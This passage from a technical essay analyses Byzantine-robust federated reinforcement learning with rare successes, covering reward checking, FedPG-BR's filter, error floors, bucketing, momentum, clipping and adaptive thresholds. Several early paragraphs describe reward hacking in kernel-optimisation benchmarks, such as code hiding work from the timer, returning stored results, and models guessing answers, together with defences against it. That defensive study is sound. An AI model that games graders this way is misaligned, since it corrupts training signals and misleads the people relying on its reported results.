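Checking reported successes also takes little work because successes are rare. In a batch of 1,000 rollouts with e = 10 per cent and p = 1 per cent, there would be about 9 honest successes and at most about 100 forged ones. The server would have to check about 11 per cent of the batch if every attacker forged a success, and about 1 per cent if none did. This does not catch attackers who report their successes as failures, but they can hide only about 10 per cent of the genuine successes.

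An outlier filter can flag results for checking instead of removing them. When a kernel's speedup was above 3 or more than twice the previous maximum, Li and colleagues measured it again on a second GPU of the same type. They accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 per cent. They also had a second model examine the code after a sudden jump in reward. But they also clipped normalised rewards at 1.5, whether or not the result was legitimate. In a group of 16 with one working kernel, this would cut that kernel's advantage from 3.87 to 1.5.

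Mathematics problems with known answers are the easiest to check, since comparing two answers takes almost no compute compared with generating a long response. Formal proofs are similar, because software can recheck every step. For code, the server has to run the tests, which is usually practical if the tests are sound. A worker that reports success on a wrong answer will fail such a check immediately.

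In a simulator, the server can replay a rollout by repeating the recorded actions from the same starting point with the same random numbers, then check whether the reward is the same. A rollout on a physical robot or in a conversation with a person can't be repeated exactly, so the first success may have been genuine even if a second attempt fails.

A second check is more useful if it doesn't share the first one's errors. In the earlier example, about half of the rewarded rollouts were false successes at p = 0.01. An independent check that accepts 1 per cent of false successes would reduce their share from 50 to about 1 per cent. Running the same flawed grader again would leave that share unchanged, because the grader would accept the same wrong answers.

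Li and colleagues' second GPU can catch random timing fluctuations, as intended, but not a program that hides work from the timer, because the program hides it on both machines. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a similar case, in which kernels returned stored results from an earlier run. The results passed the correctness checks, so repeating the checks would not have exposed the problem.

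Useful checks examine something the original grader did not. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original inputs and on versions multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. Multiplying by −1 exposes the kernel that worked only without negative numbers. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel cannot alter.

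Physical limits provide another independent check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates that an Nvidia H100 chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in a common number format, so a faster measurement indicates that something is wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) computes similar limits automatically and sends any faster result for review. The review is needed because the limits are calculated only from the sizes of the inputs, and a genuine shortcut that exploits their values, such as repeated entries in a matrix, might beat them.

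A correct answer may still come from a bad method. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* cites a finding by the research organisation Epoch AI that models often guess answers to advanced mathematics problems without working through the intended reasoning. If a check compares only the final answer, rerunning it won't catch a lucky guess, and reinforcing that guess may teach the policy to keep guessing.

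Designers of graders also cannot anticipate every exploit. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that after it blocked the known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. It recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring output. With DeepSeek-R1's 512 rollouts per step and a success rate of 1 per cent, they would have to inspect about five outputs per step, or about 5,000 over 1,000 steps.

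## The trade-off between robustness and sample efficiency

If the argument's conclusion is right, a filter that protects against bad workers must also make the learner use more rollouts. The main evidence against this is FedPG-BR, a federated method by Fan and colleagues, who prove that its filter keeps every honest worker and requires no extra rollouts when no worker is Byzantine. However, the proof assumes a limit on how far any single rollout can be from the average, and a rare success is very far from it.

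### How FedPG-BR filters gradients

The limit is a constant σ. For every rollout τ under every policy, the rollout's gradient g(τ) must satisfy

‖g(τ) − ∇J‖ ≤ σ

where ∇J is the true gradient. An average over many rollouts usually lies much closer to ∇J than σ. With K workers running B rollouts each, all honest averages lie within

T = 2σ × √(V/B), where V = 2 ln(2K/δ)

of one another, except with a small probability δ that the operator chooses. Once the workers have sent their averages, the server takes three steps.

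1. It collects the gradients that lie within T of more than half of all the gradients. It takes the one closest to the collection's mean as the centre and keeps every gradient within T of that centre.
2. If this leaves fewer than (1 − α)K gradients, where α is again the contamination fraction, it repeats the first step with the wider threshold 2σ.
3. It averages the gradients it kept and uses the result for several policy updates, correcting each with a few rollouts of its own.

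Two honest gradients are never more than 2σ apart, so the wider threshold is meant to keep all of them. A Byzantine gradient that passes the filter is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

The proof's conclusion that the centre lies within σ of the true gradient does not always follow. In one counterexample, 11 of 20 workers are honest. Measured in units of σ from the true gradient, the honest workers send −1 once, 0 eight times and +1 twice, while the nine Byzantine workers send 1.3 once and 3 eight times. With the wider threshold, all 20 gradients pass the majority test and their mean is about 1.3, so the server picks the Byzantine 1.3 as the centre and drops the honest −1. This case requires almost half of the workers to collude and an unusual spread of honest gradients, so the guarantee should hold in most practical settings.

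### The cost that the theory predicts

Fan and colleagues measure sample efficiency by the number of rollouts each worker needs before the expected squared length of the gradient falls to ε. Their result is of the order

1/(ε^(5/3) K^(2/3)) + α^(4/3)/ε^(5/3)

The first term falls as the number of workers, K, grows. The second term comes from Byzantine workers and does not fall with K. The two are equal when K = 1/α², where α is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, so with 10 per cent Byzantine workers, a federation gains little from growing beyond about 100 workers. When α is zero, the second term disappears, which is the basis for the claim that the filter does not reduce sample efficiency when there are no attackers.

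This formula leaves out large constants. In the full theorem, the error from Byzantine workers is 12α²KV times the error from ordinary sampling noise. For 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, and δ = 0.0001, V is 25.8, so the factor is 62.

The theorem also guarantees only a small gradient, and in the running example the squared gradient is already 0.0001 at p = 0.01. With 100 rollouts per worker, the Byzantine term alone adds 0.29 to the bound on the squared gradient, or four times that according to the proof in the appendix. Each worker would need hundreds of thousands of rollouts before the bound guaranteed any progress.

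### Tests with three faulty workers out of ten

Fan and colleagues ran experiments on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated animal run), with ten runs per setting. They first trained with honest workers only, and learning became faster as the federation grew from one worker to three and then ten.

They then made three of the ten workers Byzantine. In separate tests, these workers sent random vectors, ignored the policy and acted at random, or sent the true gradient multiplied by −2.5. Two methods without a filter did worse with these ten workers than a single worker did alone, and in some tests they did not learn at all. FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest workers. It did only slightly worse against colluding attackers who knew how the filter worked and aimed for the edge of what it would accept.

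These are good results for tasks that give rewards throughout an attempt. None of the tests isolates a rare success. They also don't measure how much the filter alone reduces sample efficiency, because the runs without attackers compare federations of different sizes and different algorithms, not FedPG-BR with and without its filter.

The experimental settings also differ from the theory. The server estimated σ as 0.06 for CartPole, 0.07 for LunarLander and 0.9 for HalfCheetah, and δ was 0.6. For HalfCheetah's batches of about 48 rollouts, the theorem requires δ to be at most about 0.0004. Using 0.6 instead makes the threshold T a little more than half as wide. This did no visible harm, which suggests that honest gradients were close together on these tasks.

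### The threshold in the running example

Suppose that 20 workers run 100 rollouts each at p = 0.01. A success contributes 0.9801 and the true gradient is 0.0099, so σ must be at least 0.97. With δ = 0.0001, the largest value that the theorem allows here, the threshold is

T = 2 × 0.97 × √(25.8/100) ≈ 0.99

This threshold is about 100 times the true gradient. Honest workers send gradients as small as 0.0001 and, very rarely, larger than 0.05, so the filter keeps them all and discards no successes. But it also keeps the gradients from two Byzantine workers that each send −0.95. The average is then −0.086, which is almost nine times as large as the true gradient and in the wrong direction. Each worker would have to run about 10,000 rollouts to prevent two attackers at the edge of the threshold from reversing the update.

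A smaller σ gives better protection. If the success rate were known, σ could be set to 0.05, which would keep workers with up to five successes and drop almost none. Two attackers could then reduce the average only to about half of the true gradient. When workers average enough rollouts, a threshold can therefore limit attackers while keeping nearly all workers, but setting it requires knowing the success rate roughly.

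Estimating σ from data is risky because the sample may contain no successes. With 100 rollouts, this happens 37 per cent of the time. Every contribution in such a sample is 0.0001, so the estimated σ is zero and so is the threshold. If workers run 10 rollouts each, about 18 of the 20 workers have no success and send identical gradients. The filter keeps those 18 and excludes every worker with a success.

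The filter can discard successes even when the threshold is above zero. When the policy chooses among 100 equally likely answers, failures have slightly different gradients, each about 0.01 long. Estimating σ from failures alone gives σ ≈ 0.01 and, with 10 rollouts per worker, a threshold of T ≈ 0.03. A worker with one success sends a gradient about 0.1 away from the rest, so the filter removes it.

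### A floor under the error

No choice of threshold can avoid some error. Karimireddy and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, state a lower bound for every aggregation rule. If honest contributions differ from one another by an expected squared distance of at most ρ², there are cases in which the rule's expected squared error is at least

αρ²

For independent contributions from the same distribution, ρ² is twice the variance, so the floor on the squared error is of the order of the contamination fraction α times the variance. Adding workers does not lower this floor. The corresponding floor on the error itself shrinks only with the square root of α.

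Whether learning is possible depends on how this floor compares with the squared gradient. In the running example, the variance of a single rollout's contribution is close to p when p is small, and the squared gradient is close to p². Leaving constants aside, the signal exceeds the floor when

p² > αp, or p > α

With a contamination rate α of 10 per cent and one rollout per contribution, the success rate p must exceed roughly 10 per cent. Averaging B rollouts per worker divides the variance by B, so the condition becomes p > α/B. Ten rollouts per worker lower the required success rate to about 1 per cent, and 100 lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

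The theorem shows only that some distributions reach the floor, but the indistinguishability argument gives nearly the same limit for this distribution. With α = 10 per cent and 10 rollouts per worker, Byzantine workers can imitate the successful workers at success rates up to 1.2 per cent.

The comparison also explains why filters can seem harmless. When a policy succeeds half the time, the signal is much larger than the filter's error, so the error hardly matters. At a low success rate, the same error can be larger than the whole gradient.

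### What each remedy costs

Several changes make room between the signal and the floor. Each has its own price.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| More rollouts per worker | Fewer updates from the same number of rollouts |
| Bucketing | The server tolerates fewer Byzantine workers |
| Momentum over rounds | Updates lag behind the policy, and workers need fixed identities |
| Centred clipping | Successes shrink, and attackers keep a limited influence |
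| Adaptive thresholds | Colluding attackers can widen the threshold |
| Checking rewards | The server needs the rollouts themselves |
| Filtering that tightens later | Little protection early in training |

### More rollouts before the filter

Jordan and colleagues replace the limit on every rollout with a limit on the variance. The difference is large for rare successes. In the running example, the squared deviation of a success is 0.94 and the variance is 0.0095, about a hundredth of that. The part of their error bound that remains after long training is proportional to

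(σ²/N) × (α + 1/K)

where σ² is now the variance and N is the number of rollouts per worker. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, this falls below the squared gradient at about 15 rollouts per worker for p = 0.01 and about 150 for p = 0.001. These figures ignore the constant in the bound, so the real requirement may be much higher, but they show that it grows in proportion to 1/p. The median's requirement of about 0.69/p rollouts grows in the same way.

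Adding workers also helps more than it does under FedPG-BR's bound. For a fixed share of Byzantine workers, the number of rollouts each worker needs falls with the square root of the number of workers, K, while the Byzantine term in FedPG-BR's bound stays the same.

Their algorithm, ByzPG, applies the filter only to large batches. In most rounds, the server updates the policy from a small batch of its own rollouts, without using data from the workers. Occasionally, it requests a large batch from each worker and filters the results. Jordan and colleagues explain that in small-batch rounds, the bias from filtering would outweigh the benefit of the workers' extra data. This is direct theoretical support for the trade-off, although it follows from upper bounds on the error and not from an experiment.

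Larger batches allow fewer updates from the same number of rollouts. If a worker runs 100 rollouts per update instead of 10, it updates the policy a tenth as often. This may be a small loss when most of the forgone updates would have used batches with no success.

### Bucketing

With bucketing, the server applies the robust rule to averages over random groups of s workers. Karimireddy and colleagues prove in their 2020 paper that this divides the squared distance between honest contributions by s but can multiply the Byzantine share α by s. They recommend the largest s the rule can tolerate, up to 1/(2α) for the median and 1/(4α) for Krum.

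Both limits apply at once. For the median to register successes, a group needs s × B ≥ 0.69/p rollouts. To keep groups with a Byzantine worker in the minority, s must be below 1/(2α). Together these give

α < 0.72 × pB

With 10 rollouts per worker and p = 0.01, the server can tolerate at most about 7 per cent Byzantine workers. Apart from the constant, this is the same condition as for the error floor, so bucketing brings the median closer to the limit but cannot change the limit.

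Bucketing is most useful when workers have different tasks. In the earlier case, where the policy can solve the problems of only 3 of the 20 workers, the plain median is always zero. With four groups of five workers, the three successful workers end up in at least two groups 96 per cent of the time, and the median of the four group averages is then above zero. But two Byzantine workers could spoil two of the four groups, so the server can tolerate only one.

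An attack from the same paper shows the danger of leaving the median unmodified. Five of 25 workers copied the gradients of one honest worker, which made that worker's data look more typical than it was. No filter can single out these copies, because they are genuine gradients.

| Rule | Accuracy, same data for all (%) | Accuracy, different data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 |
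| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |

When workers held different data, every robust rule did worse than averaging, the method it was meant to improve on. The task was recognising handwritten digits, but a similar attack is easy under sparse rewards because Byzantine workers can copy a worker that had no success, which makes failure look even more typical.

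### Momentum and centred clipping

Workers can also average over time. With worker momentum, each worker sends

m = (1 − β) × (new gradient) + β × (its previous m)

where β is a number such as 0.9. The worker's message then reflects roughly its last 1/(1 − β) gradients, and the noise of honest workers partly cancels out.

In the running example, when workers run 10 rollouts each, the median without momentum is 0.0001, or 1 per cent of the true gradient. With momentum at β = 0.9, a success adds 0.0098 to a worker's message in the round it occurs, and that amount then shrinks by a tenth each round. Most workers' messages therefore still include a contribution from an earlier success. If the success rate is steady and there are many honest workers, the median of their messages is about 0.0088, or 89 per cent of the true gradient, without any additional rollouts.

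Momentum has to come before the filter to have this effect. An optimiser such as Adam averages updates the server has already filtered, so it cannot recover a success that the filter removed.

The average must also cover enough rounds to include a success. At p = 0.001, a worker with 10 rollouts per round succeeds about once in 100 rounds, so β would have to be about 0.99. By the time a success influences the median, the policy may have changed, and the old gradient may no longer point in the best direction. This matters less during a long plateau, when the policy barely changes.

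Momentum also protects against attackers who hide a small push within the normal noise and repeat it every round. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds has a permanent error on some problems. Momentum averages updates over rounds, which reduces the honest workers' noise but not the repeated push, so the push becomes easier to detect. With momentum and a suitable rule, the error from Byzantine workers shrinks as training continues.

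This requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. Fan et al. and Jordan et al. instead assume that a worker may be honest in one round and Byzantine in the next, which makes its history useless to the server. Registering participants is a partial remedy, but it conflicts with letting anyone join the pool.

In the same 2021 paper, the rule that benefited most reliably was centred clipping. The server starts from a reference value v, normally the previous round's result, and computes

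v + (1/K) × Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, r/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is worker i's contribution and r is the clipping radius. A contribution closer to v than r counts in full, and one further away counts as if it were at distance r. On a standard image-recognition task with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine in most tests, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases.

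Clipping still shrinks the gradient estimate in the running example. With 10 rollouts per worker, a radius of 0.05 and no attackers, the estimate settles at 0.0054 after repeated rounds, or 54 per cent of the true gradient. Successful workers still contribute, but at about half their full weight.

If two of the 20 workers always push the update downwards, it falls to −0.0008. Clipping gives an attacker and a successful honest worker the same maximum influence, so the larger group determines the update's direction. Attackers make up 10 per cent of the workers, and successful honest workers make up 8.6 per cent. With 20 rollouts per worker, the share of successful honest workers rises to 16 per cent and the update points in the right direction again.

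The guarantee for centred clipping covers contamination of up to 10 per cent. Its error bound is 4,000αρ². Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 4,000, so the bound is of little use for predicting performance.

### Thresholds that adapt to each round

A server can avoid fixing σ in advance by measuring how much the gradients differ. Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026), in *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, apply this to companies that compete to provide communication and computing services with drones. They keep FedPG-BR's two-stage filter but replace σ in every round with

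mean distance + w × standard deviation of the distances

taken over all pairs of gradients, where w is an adjustable weight. Their simulation had five companies, two of which sent very noisy gradients, and batches of 120 to 130 rollouts. They report better service and greater robustness than with baselines that included a fixed threshold.

In the running example, this rule can keep successes that a fixed σ near zero would exclude. Suppose there are 20 workers with 10 rollouts each, a weight of 1, and δ = 0.6 as in the FedPG-BR experiments. If two workers have one success each, their gradients are 0.098 away from the other 18. The threshold is 0.104, so the filter keeps both. If only one worker has a success, the average distance is smaller, so the threshold falls to 0.072 and the filter drops that worker's gradient.

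The adaptive threshold grows in proportion to the distances, whatever causes them. Two attackers that both send −10 produce the same pattern as two successful workers, only about a hundred times larger. The threshold becomes 10.7, the filter keeps both attackers, and the average update is about −1. With a weight below 0.9, the filter would exclude the attackers but also the two successful workers. The adaptive threshold lets the server filter updates without knowing the scale of honest gradients, but it does not help the server decide whether two unusual workers are right or wrong.

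### Selecting by checked rewards

Rechecking successes removes that ambiguity, so a confirmed success can keep its full weight however far it lies from the rest. But checking the reward is not enough if workers send only gradients, because a Byzantine worker could solve a problem, prove it, and attach a harmful gradient. The server has to receive the rollout and compute the gradient itself. This is practical for language models, where the rollout is text and processing it once takes much less time than generating it token by token. The privacy requirement in federated learning rules this remedy out, although it would do the most to ease the trade-off.

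### Filtering that tightens as success becomes common

The filter does most of its damage while p is small, so a server could leave it off at first and turn it on later. Greenberg and colleagues' soft-risk schedule takes a similar approach to risk-averse training.

In the running example, raising the success rate from 1 to 50 per cent takes 5,100 time units with the median and 108 with the plain average. If the server uses the plain average until the success rate reaches 10 per cent and the median afterwards, the total is 153.

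That schedule leaves training unprotected for 95 of the 153 time units. It is suitable when the filter is meant to stabilise training against accidental outliers. If attackers are present from the start, the server could instead clip each contribution at 0.1 in the early phase and switch to the median later. Without an attack, training then takes about 810 time units, which is more than seven times as long as with no filter but less than a sixth as long as with the median alone.

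The server also needs to know when to switch the filter on. If it relies on workers' reported success rates, attackers can exaggerate them to trigger the filter too early, or report only failures to delay it. The server can avoid this problem by running its own rollouts, as it already does in FedPG-BR and ByzPG. A few hundred rollouts are enough to distinguish a success rate of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent.
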